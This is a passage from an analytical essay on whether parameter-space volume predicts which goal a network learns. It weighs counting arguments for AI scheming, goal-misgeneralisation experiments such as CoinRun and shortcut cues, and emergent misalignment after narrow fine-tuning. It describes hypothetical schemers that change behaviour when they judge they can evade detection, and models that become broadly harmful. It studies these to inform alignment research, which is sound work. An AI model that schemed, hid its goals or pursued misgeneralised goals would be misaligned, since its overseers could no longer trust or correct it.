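Zack Davis, another commenter, had first given the post "a very grudging +9" for its parallel with overfitting. Davis objected that one shouldn't treat goals as equally probable, since simple goals ought to be more likely, and asked what a correct argument would look like. After Byrnes's reply, Davis lowered the rating to +1, explaining that the earlier comments had assumed that networks penalise long computations as well as long descriptions.

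This was only a partial retraction. In a later exchange, Davis asked what counting goals adds once simplicity determines their weights. Most lottery tickets lose, so your ticket will probably lose, but this inference depends on every ticket having the same chance. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though nearly all the possible values are wrong. The reply was that one multiplies the number of goals by their relative probabilities, and that under any reasonable weighting, the goals people don't want far outweigh those they do. Davis answered that such a general claim would also rule out image classifiers and language assistants that follow unfamiliar instructions, both of which work.

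The formula settles the narrower disagreement by showing that counting still matters after weighting. Many small volumes can together exceed one large one, but neither side has the numbers to show that they do.

### Which distribution to draw from

A forum post from May 2026, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, makes the case against indifference with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a random chord of a circle, and ask how likely it is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer depends on the method:

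- With two random endpoints on the circumference, the probability is 1/3.
- With a random point on a random radius, and the chord at right angles to the radius there, it is 1/2.
- With a random midpoint inside the circle, it is 1/4.

Each method treats some quantity as uniformly distributed, and "random" has no meaning until we choose that quantity. The post compares talk of a space of possible goals to a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and similarly, a set of goals may look large or small depending on how we represent the minds that have them.

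One commenter objected that the choice hardly matters. Of all the possible weight settings for an enormous transformer, the commenter argued, a tiny fraction would be superintelligent, and a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. Making friendliness common would require building very specific information into the distribution. The commenter did not think this settles the outcome, because training changes the odds enormously. In an illustration with made-up numbers, the chance of a friendly system rose from practically nothing to about 20% after pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and perhaps 50% after further training.

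The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet evolution produces legs easily, because it does not pick sequences at random. The author accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence, but thinks they should count for less the further they are from how people train these systems.

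Bertrand's paradox does not arise for P_B, at least, because programmers choose how to initialise a network and so know the distribution its weights are drawn from. Bertrand's question likewise has one answer once we know how the chord is drawn. The main uncertainties are which functions belong to each goal and how closely training resembles sampling. We also learn little from the fraction of all weight settings that are friendly alone, because nearly all settings compute nothing useful and fail to fit the training data. The relevant comparison is among the settings that fit.

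### What counts as having a goal

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a "goal slot" that training could fill with almost anything. They use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour. Their own view, goal reductionism, is that a network learns many rules of thumb that apply in different contexts, and that "goal" is a label people use to sum up the resulting behaviour.

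They argue, partly on practical grounds, that there is little reason to expect a network to have a separate slot for its goal. A system whose goal could be swapped freely would have to keep information that is useless for its present task in case it was needed for another goal. Training a whole network for one task also usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

They add that an explicit internal objective might not describe what the system does. For example, a hospital program could ask a language model for N operation plans, score each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and choose the plan with the lowest score. Its behaviour would depend on which plans the language model tends to suggest as well as on the scores. Increasing N would probably lead to plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, and not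 necessarily to cunning schemes for avoiding lawsuits.

This example supports the claim that an internal objective can differ from the goal of the whole system. However, the system has a fixed scorer and no understanding of its own situation, so it provides little evidence about a model that can reason about what its objective requires.

Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that natural selection cannot distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at small black dots, since both catch the same flies. They reply that there doesn't need to be a precise fact about which of these the frog aims at. Evolution only has to produce frogs that behave suitably in the situations they are likely to meet.

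The formula for P_B(G|S) does not need a goal slot, because it defines a goal by the functions that pursue it. A realist about goals might want to distinguish two networks that give the same outputs on every input but have different internal goals. G would then have to be a set of parameter settings instead of functions, and one would need a way to identify a network's goal from its parameters. Belrose and Pope argue that a goal cannot change without changing behaviour in some possible situation. If so, a full specification of the function is enough to determine the goal.

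Reductionism does not remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs, though. A frog that snaps at flies and one that snaps at black dots will behave differently in a room full of black dots. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which patterns of behaviour will dominate outside the range of the training data.

The formula also has a problem because one function can satisfy several goals. In the two-input unit trained on (1,1)→1, "x1 or x2" has probability 1/2, and "x1" and "x2" have 1/4 each. If one goal is to output 1 whenever x1 is on, and another is to output 1 whenever x2 is on, then "x1 or x2" satisfies both. Each goal therefore has probability 3/4, and the two add up to 3/2. We could define the goals more strictly, as outputting 1 exactly when x1 is on and exactly when x2 is on. Each then has probability 1/4, and "x1 or x2", which has half of the volume, satisfies neither.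 A goal's probability is therefore meaningless unless we state the rule for assigning functions to goals.

### Simple goals and simple functions

The argument from volume also assumes that a goal with a short description corresponds to functions with a large volume. "Win at chess" is a short description, and a short program can play chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but the search would cover an astronomical number of positions. A network with a fixed number of layers can't run that search, so it has to rely on learned patterns, which take many parameters.

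Computation therefore matters as well as description length. Byrnes distinguishes a prior that depends only on a program's length in bits from one that also penalises its running time. He notes that deception requires more computation than honesty because the system must keep track of both the truth and its story. He thinks this is evidence against scheming, though it might be extremely weak. In a feed-forward network, a longer computation takes up more layers and units rather than more time, and fixing the parameters of those layers and units reduces the volume. P(f) automatically accounts for this reduction, whereas a comparison of goal descriptions leaves it out.

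A simple goal may also score badly on smoothness. Belrose and Pope argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically when subtle cues indicate that it can get away with scheming. The experiments on random networks and the theorem about transformers do point to a bias towards smooth functions.

But the bias applies before training, and training can overcome it when the data require sharp changes. Changing one word in a question can reverse the correct answer, and language models often get both versions right. A capable model may therefore already be able to react strongly to small cues. It is unknown how much more volume a schemer would lose by using this ability for one more purpose.

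Even if training found the simplest goal that fits, that goal might not be the intended one. Davis makes this point while arguing that simple goals should be favoured. Carlsmith considers a model with a detailed understanding of the world, for which "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal. If training selected strongly for simplicity and its path made no difference, such a model could become a schemer with the goal of maximising hydrogen, even though it was trained only to collect gold coins.

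Carlsmith doubts such predictions. A model may more easily adopt goals that matter during training because it already uses the relevant concepts, but this would apply to the intended goal and the pursuit of reward as well as to schemers' goals. The intended goal may also be simple. "Get gold coins" is much simpler than "act in accordance with human values", and Hubinger and his co-authors have suggested that predicting the next token accurately is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. So whether simplicity favours the intended goal probably depends on the training task.

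### Measuring volume where the goals disagree

The measurements of P_B and P_OPT described earlier cannot distinguish between goals that agree on ordinary test inputs. If the intended goal and its rival agree on every input used to tell functions apart, they count as one function, and the volume measured for that function includes both.

Methods that match perfectly on the test inputs can still differ widely on other inputs. If the two-input unit is trained on (1,1)→1 and tested only on (0,0), it always outputs 0 on the test input, so every network that fits the training example computes the same function on these two inputs. Random sampling and all the training methods in the earlier comparison therefore match perfectly. But they differ on (1,0) and (0,1), and the probability of "x1 or x2" ranges from 1/4 to 1 depending on the method.

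To test whether volume predicts which goal a network learns, someone would have to measure P_B and P_OPT on inputs where the goals disagree.

1. Choose two rules that give the same answers on the training set S, and make a list D of inputs on which they give different answers.
2. Before looking at any results, decide how consistently a network must follow a rule on D to count as pursuing it, and keep a third category for networks that follow neither.
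3. Train many networks on S from random starting points and record the share in each category. This estimates P_OPT(G|S).
4. Estimate the same shares for random networks that fit S, which gives P_B(G|S).
5. Add a few examples to S that distinguish the rules, and check whether both sets of shares change by the same amount.

This needs fewer samples than comparing individual functions, because each category contains a huge number of functions. With 10,000 independent samples, the standard error of a category's share is at most half a percentage point, even if no function occurs twice. For wide networks, the Gaussian process can supply the random samples. For smaller ones, the Wang-Landau algorithm could supply them if Q counted the inputs in D on which a network follows the first rule, instead of correct test images. It would then estimate how much volume corresponds to each degree of adherence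 to the rule.

None of the comparisons of P_B with P_OPT described earlier did this. Close agreement would be good evidence that volume predicts which rule these networks learn, while a large difference would show that the optimiser has an influence that can't be seen on ordinary test images. The Gaussian process leaves out feature learning, so a difference found with it alone could also come from the approximation. Sampling finite-width networks would help separate the two explanations.

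The same experiment on a large language model is not feasible, because nobody can draw random networks that fit its training data. For scheming, D would also be hard to build. A schemer would behave differently only when it judged that it could succeed, so D would have to include situations that convince it of this. Experimenters could still run a partial test on a small network, using training data that never contain a certain rare cue. They could compare the volume of the functions that follow one rule everywhere with that of the functions that follow it except when the cue appears. This would measure how much volume is lost by switching behaviour on a cue, but not how much is lost by having a reason to switch.

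## Experiments in which several goals fit the training data

Researchers have done the training half of such a test several times, by training networks on data that two or more rules fit and then using new inputs to see which rule the networks had learned. They have not done the other half, which is to sample random networks that fit the same data. In the main study of image cues, researchers inferred parameter-space volume from indirect measurements, and in the best-known game experiments, researchers mentioned it only as a possible explanation.

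### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several visual cues predict the label equally well. Their images show simple symbols on a black background. Suppose every symbol in class 1 is small, red and square, every symbol in class 2 is medium-sized, green and elliptical, and every symbol in class 3 is large, blue and triangular. A network can then classify all the training images correctly by size, colour or shape alone. A large red ellipse distinguishes the three rules, because the size rule puts it in class 3, the colour rule in class 1 and the shape rule in class 2.

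The main experiment used orientation as a fourth cue. Four cues with three values each give 81 combinations, and only three of them occur in training. There are 3⁷⁸, or about 1.6 × 10³⁷, ways to label the other 78, and four of these follow a single cue throughout. If all the labellings were equally likely, a network would practically never follow a single cue throughout.

The networks nearly always followed colour. Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a transformer that reads an image as a series of patches), each from ten random starts. All three designs were close to 100% accurate on the full set of combinations when colour was scored as the correct answer. The convolutional network was also somewhat sensitive to scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was not among the cues, the networks followed scale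 instead.

The result was less clear for photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity predicted the label equally well. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but these cues together could not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on the ambiguous images. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled, so a list of candidate rules may leave out one that networks use.

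They conclude that solutions based on the preferred cues are far more abundant in parameter space, and give three kinds of evidence. First, they trained convolutional networks to follow each cue, using images in which only that cue predicted the label. They shifted the parameters by increasing distances, trained again, and recorded when the network stopped following its original cue. Second, they found paths of almost zero loss between networks that followed different cues, and measured how much of each path consisted of networks following each cue. On the path from colour to orientation, most of the networks followed colour. Third, they estimated each cue's complexity by the number of parameters a network needed to learn it with less than 1% training error.

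| Cue | Rank by preference | Rank by distance before the cue changed | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

The complexity ranking matches the preferences exactly, which is good evidence that these networks choose rules that are simple for them to compute. The evidence about volume is weaker. The distance test measures a basin of attraction, which depends on the optimiser, and it ranks scale and shape in the opposite order. The paths are one-dimensional, so the length of a path through a region does not show how wide the region is in the hundreds of thousands of other directions. Scimeca and colleagues connect complexity with abundance using the upper bound described earlier, which cannot show that a simple rule has a large volume.

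Researchers could apply the Gaussian-process test proposed earlier to these images, using the mixed combinations as the inputs on which the rules disagree. Without that test, the experiment is stronger evidence of a preference for simple cues than of volume as the cause of that preference.

### The coin at the right-hand end

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else in testing, the agents generally ignored it and went to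 the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

Even after the test, it is not obvious which wrong goal the agent had learned. The agent had two trained components, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, so "go right" describes the actor. But the critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, which fits the goal "reach the wall".

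In the same study, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This agrees with the preference for colour over shape in the image experiments.

Langosco and colleagues did not measure volume, but they cite the simplicity bias of neural networks as one reason an agent might learn the wrong goal. Another reason they give, unrelated to volume, is that a substitute goal may provide more frequent feedback than the intended one. In a game with keys and chests, for example, only opening a chest earned a reward, but the agent learned to collect every key, including keys it had no use for.

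When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and higher percentages helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of every level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

The 2% figure does not hold for other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour. In one of their mazes, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay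 on a dish.

They also prove that training may still produce a policy with the substitute goal if few levels separate the goals. Suppose that the return, the total reward in a level, lies between 0 and 1, and that 1% of levels separate the goals. A policy that pursues the substitute goal perfectly then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at that policy. The theorem establishes only that this can happen, and predicting whether it will requires knowing which policies training favours.

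Training methods that select levels with high regret, where the agent's return is far below the best possible, did better. If the mouse ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so it trains on more of them. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the goals. The most advanced method, which was given the true best return for each level, worked in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%. Because selecting levels this way changes the training data, it can correct the goal whatever the parameter-space volumes are.

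*CoinRun* (2023) describes a different remedy. An agent trained with the coin at the right continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere. It received no information about rewards on those levels, but it generalised correctly. Unlabelled levels cannot exclude any function from P_B, so this success must come from the learning algorithm.

### A complexity measurement for corner-seeking and cheese-seeking

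The failures seen when 1% of training levels were separating levels are a problem for the simplest version of the volume argument. A set of 100,000 levels would contain 1,000 separating levels, and guess-and-check that accepts only perfect scores would reject a policy that ignored the cheese at the first one it failed. The posterior has to give imperfect policies some weight to describe training that tolerates a few failures.

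Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, provide such a posterior. They extend singular learning theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with the regret. After n episodes, the weight of the region around a policy with average regret G is roughly

e^(−nG) × n^(−λ)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast the region's volume shrinks as the limit on regret tightens. A simple policy with some regret can outweigh a complex policy with none until n is large enough. For two policies whose regrets differ by δG and whose coefficients differ by δλ, the preference changes when

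n / ln n = δλ / δG

They tested this on an 11 × 11 grid without a maze. In 60% of the training levels the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, and in the rest it was in the top left corner. Training typically went through three stages. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese on the way if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the average estimates of λ for these stages were 28, 126 and 329, so policies with lower regret were more complex.

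This is the closest thing to a volume measurement for competing goals, but the goals did not fit the training data equally well. The cheese was often away from the corner, so the corner-seeking policy did not earn the maximum reward. The coefficient also depends on the particular parameter setting, not just the policy. During the last stage, it gradually fell although the policy hardly changed.

The formula suggests why rare separating levels take so long to have an effect. With the measured difference of about 203 between the last two stages, the posterior switches to cheese-seeking after about 250,000 episodes if corner-seeking adds 0.01 to average regret. If separating levels become ten times as rare, the added regret falls to 0.001 and the switch comes after about 3 million episodes, assuming the coefficients stay the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made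 the agent slightly more robust in the maze with the dish, which is at least in the predicted direction.

A fair comparison of volumes would use only levels with the cheese in the corner, where both policies earn the maximum reward. Estimating λ around each policy would not be enough, because regret on those levels does not depend on what the mouse does when the cheese is elsewhere. The low-regret region around a cheese-seeking policy would therefore include policies that ignore the cheese. One would have to sample low-regret policies and classify each by its behaviour on the other levels.

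### Narrow and broad misbehaviour in language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In 2025, Betley and co-authors found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code could also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues write in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the finding was published considered the result highly unexpected.

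At least two rules could fit this kind of data. The model could give bad answers only on the topic of its fine-tuning, which is the narrow rule, or on every topic, which is the broad rule. Models often end up closer to the broad rule, even though a person might consider the narrow one the obvious reading of a dataset about a single topic.

Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every dataset caused a similar degree of broad misalignment, and more than insecure code did. Subtly incorrect advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously incorrect advice.

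Very small changes to a model can produce the effect. A rank-1 adapter adds the product of one column of numbers and one row to a weight matrix. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, fine-tuning then adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues used such adapters on only nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single rank-1 adapter is enough.

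Why do models learn the broad rule? Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a 2026 study by Soligo and co-authors, which compared the two kinds of solution by their efficiency and stability and found the general one much easier to reach. Neither property is the same as volume, but both could be related to it. Suppose that efficiency means fitting the data with a small change to the parameters, and stability means tolerating random changes afterwards. If we draw parameters from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ centred on the original model, the probability of landing in a small region of volume V at a distance r is roughly proportional to

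V × e^(−r²/2σ²)

Efficiency (a small r) and stability (a large V) both make a solution more probable. However, small differences in stability are hard to interpret, because a slightly larger radius can mean a vastly larger volume, as it did for the poisoned networks. Comparing two particular solutions also leaves out how many other solutions follow each rule. Rank-1 adapters may be the best place to estimate the total volume of each rule by sampling, because they have comparatively few parameters.

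Zhang and colleagues tested whether different step-size schedules could lead training to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and looked for runs that fitted the data at least as well as others but caused less broad misalignment. They found no meaningful difference, and the largest gap shrank as they evaluated more answers. This could be because narrow solutions have little volume near the original model, or because all the schedules led training along much the same path.

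They also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using the most upvoted answers in one dataset and the most downvoted in another. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. Good answers do not teach a model to be harmful, so part of the effect may come from forgetting earlier safety training rather than from learning a broad harmful rule.

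*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says the reason for the broad generalisation is still contested. It also cites evidence that misalignment scores change substantially when different judges or thresholds are applied to the same answers, and that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Different fine-tuned models can also be misaligned in different ways. Comparing the volumes of "narrow" and "broad" misbehaviour will require a rule for classifying models that depends less on the judge.

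### What replaces P(f) after pretraining

P(f) is the wrong prior for these experiments because fine-tuning starts from pretrained parameters rather than random ones. For example, a fine-tuning set might contain 6,000 questions with bad answers. The fine-tuned model would keep most of what it learned in pretraining, but there would be no reason to expect a random network that fitted those answers to contain any other knowledge about the world.

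In an ideal Bayesian learner, the posterior after pretraining would become the prior for fine-tuning, so P_B(f|S₀) would replace P(f), where S₀ is the earlier training data. This is hard to apply even in theory, because the fine-tuning data can contradict the earlier data. If a model first learns to give good medical advice and then bad advice in answer to the same questions, no function fits both datasets exactly. To allow for forgetting, the posterior would need to assign some probability to functions that make errors on the old data.

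A more practical replacement is the probability of a function near the pretrained parameters θ₀:

P₀(f) = probability that θ₀ + ε computes f

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. The two-input unit shows how much this can matter. Suppose that pretraining left it with the weights (3, −1), which compute "x1", and that the fine-tuning set is the single example (1,1)→1.

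| Distribution of weights | x1 or x2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Around (3, −1), σ = 1 | 17% | 83% | about 0.02% |

The percentages are shares of the draws that fit the example. Near the pretrained weights, "x1" is by far the most probable function, although "x1 or x2" has twice its volume at random initialisation. But this depends on σ. With σ = 10, the starting point matters much less and "x1 or x2" is back at 51%. Programmers choose the distribution for random initialisation, but after pretraining there is only one starting point, so researchers have to justify the width of the neighbourhood.

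Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured a related quantity in real language models. They define solution density as the probability that random noise added to the pretrained parameters improves a task score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ₀ + ε) ≥ s(θ₀) + m]

where s is the score. With σ = 0.005, the density rose steadily with size in a family of models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Different changes helped with different tasks. When Gan and Isola drew thousands of random changes, kept the best 50 and let the resulting models vote on each answer, accuracy was often as good as after standard training methods. Guess-and-check can therefore be useful in a large pretrained model, even though it would be hopeless from a random start.

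The neighbourhood also depended on what the model had learned before. Without pretraining, random changes to a small network trained to continue curves had almost no effect on its predictions. After pretraining on many types of curve, the changes produced a variety of plausible continuations, but there was little variety after pretraining on straight lines alone.

However, the models counted in this density may not have new skills. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then matched or exceeded them on most reasoning tasks by adding a random bias to the model's output scores, without changing its parameters. They attribute the gains to producing varied answers, selecting and voting. Gan and Isola themselves note that part of the improvement comes from better formatting. To compare goals, one would have to replace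 the task score with a test on inputs where the goals would lead to different behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that the pretrained model affects where misbehaviour appears. Zhang and colleagues compared how harmless a model's answers to particular questions were after pretraining alone and after narrow fine-tuning. For 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.30 across seven fine-tuned models, so the pretrained scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the later ones. The internal activations a question produced before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of that variation, though neither result measures P₀(f).

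### What replaces P(f) when a policy generates its own data

In reinforcement learning from random initial parameters, the initialisation distribution can still serve as the prior, but S poses a difficulty because an agent's actions determine which situations it encounters and which rewards it receives. An image classifier, by contrast, is trained on the same images whatever it outputs.

Suppose that 2% of levels have a misplaced coin and that an agent heading right happens to touch the coin in 5% of those levels. In 1,000 episodes, 20 levels could distinguish the two goals, but the agent would be rewarded for touching a misplaced coin in only one. Under the simple training rule that Elliott and colleagues use, an episode without any reward does not change the parameters. An agent that explored more would get more evidence from the same levels. Two agents can therefore end up with different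 goals partly because they collected different data, even if they started with the same prior.

Elliott and colleagues deal with this by recording which policy produced each episode. Their posterior is

p(w|D_n) ∝ φ(w) × e^(−nG_n(w))

where φ is the prior density of the parameters w, D_n is the record of n episodes, and G_n is the estimated regret:

G_n(w) = (1/n) × Σ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] × g(τᵢ)

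Here τᵢ is an episode produced by the policy with parameters wᵢ, g(τᵢ) is its regret, and q gives the probability of the episode under each policy. If a candidate policy would produce a recorded episode twice as often as the policy that produced it, that episode counts double. The calculation does not require a model of the game, because the game's probabilities cancel out.

If the earlier policies never go near a misplaced coin, the correction has no such episodes to reweight and cannot estimate how well a coin-seeking policy would do. The posterior therefore depends on the history of training, whereas P_B depends only on the network and a fixed dataset.

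Replacing the estimate with the true average regret over all levels, G(w), gives a comparison that doesn't depend on this history. The probability of a goal is then the share of φ(w)e^(−nG(w)) that belongs to policies pursuing it. Elliott and colleagues calculated this regret exactly for a small grid. But the replacement leaves out exploration, which may determine which goal an agent learns. Elliott and colleagues also describe the exact relation between their posterior and the results of gradient-based training as an open problem.

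When reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, the prior φ has to describe the neighbourhood of the pretrained parameters, and the regret has to replace a fixed training set.
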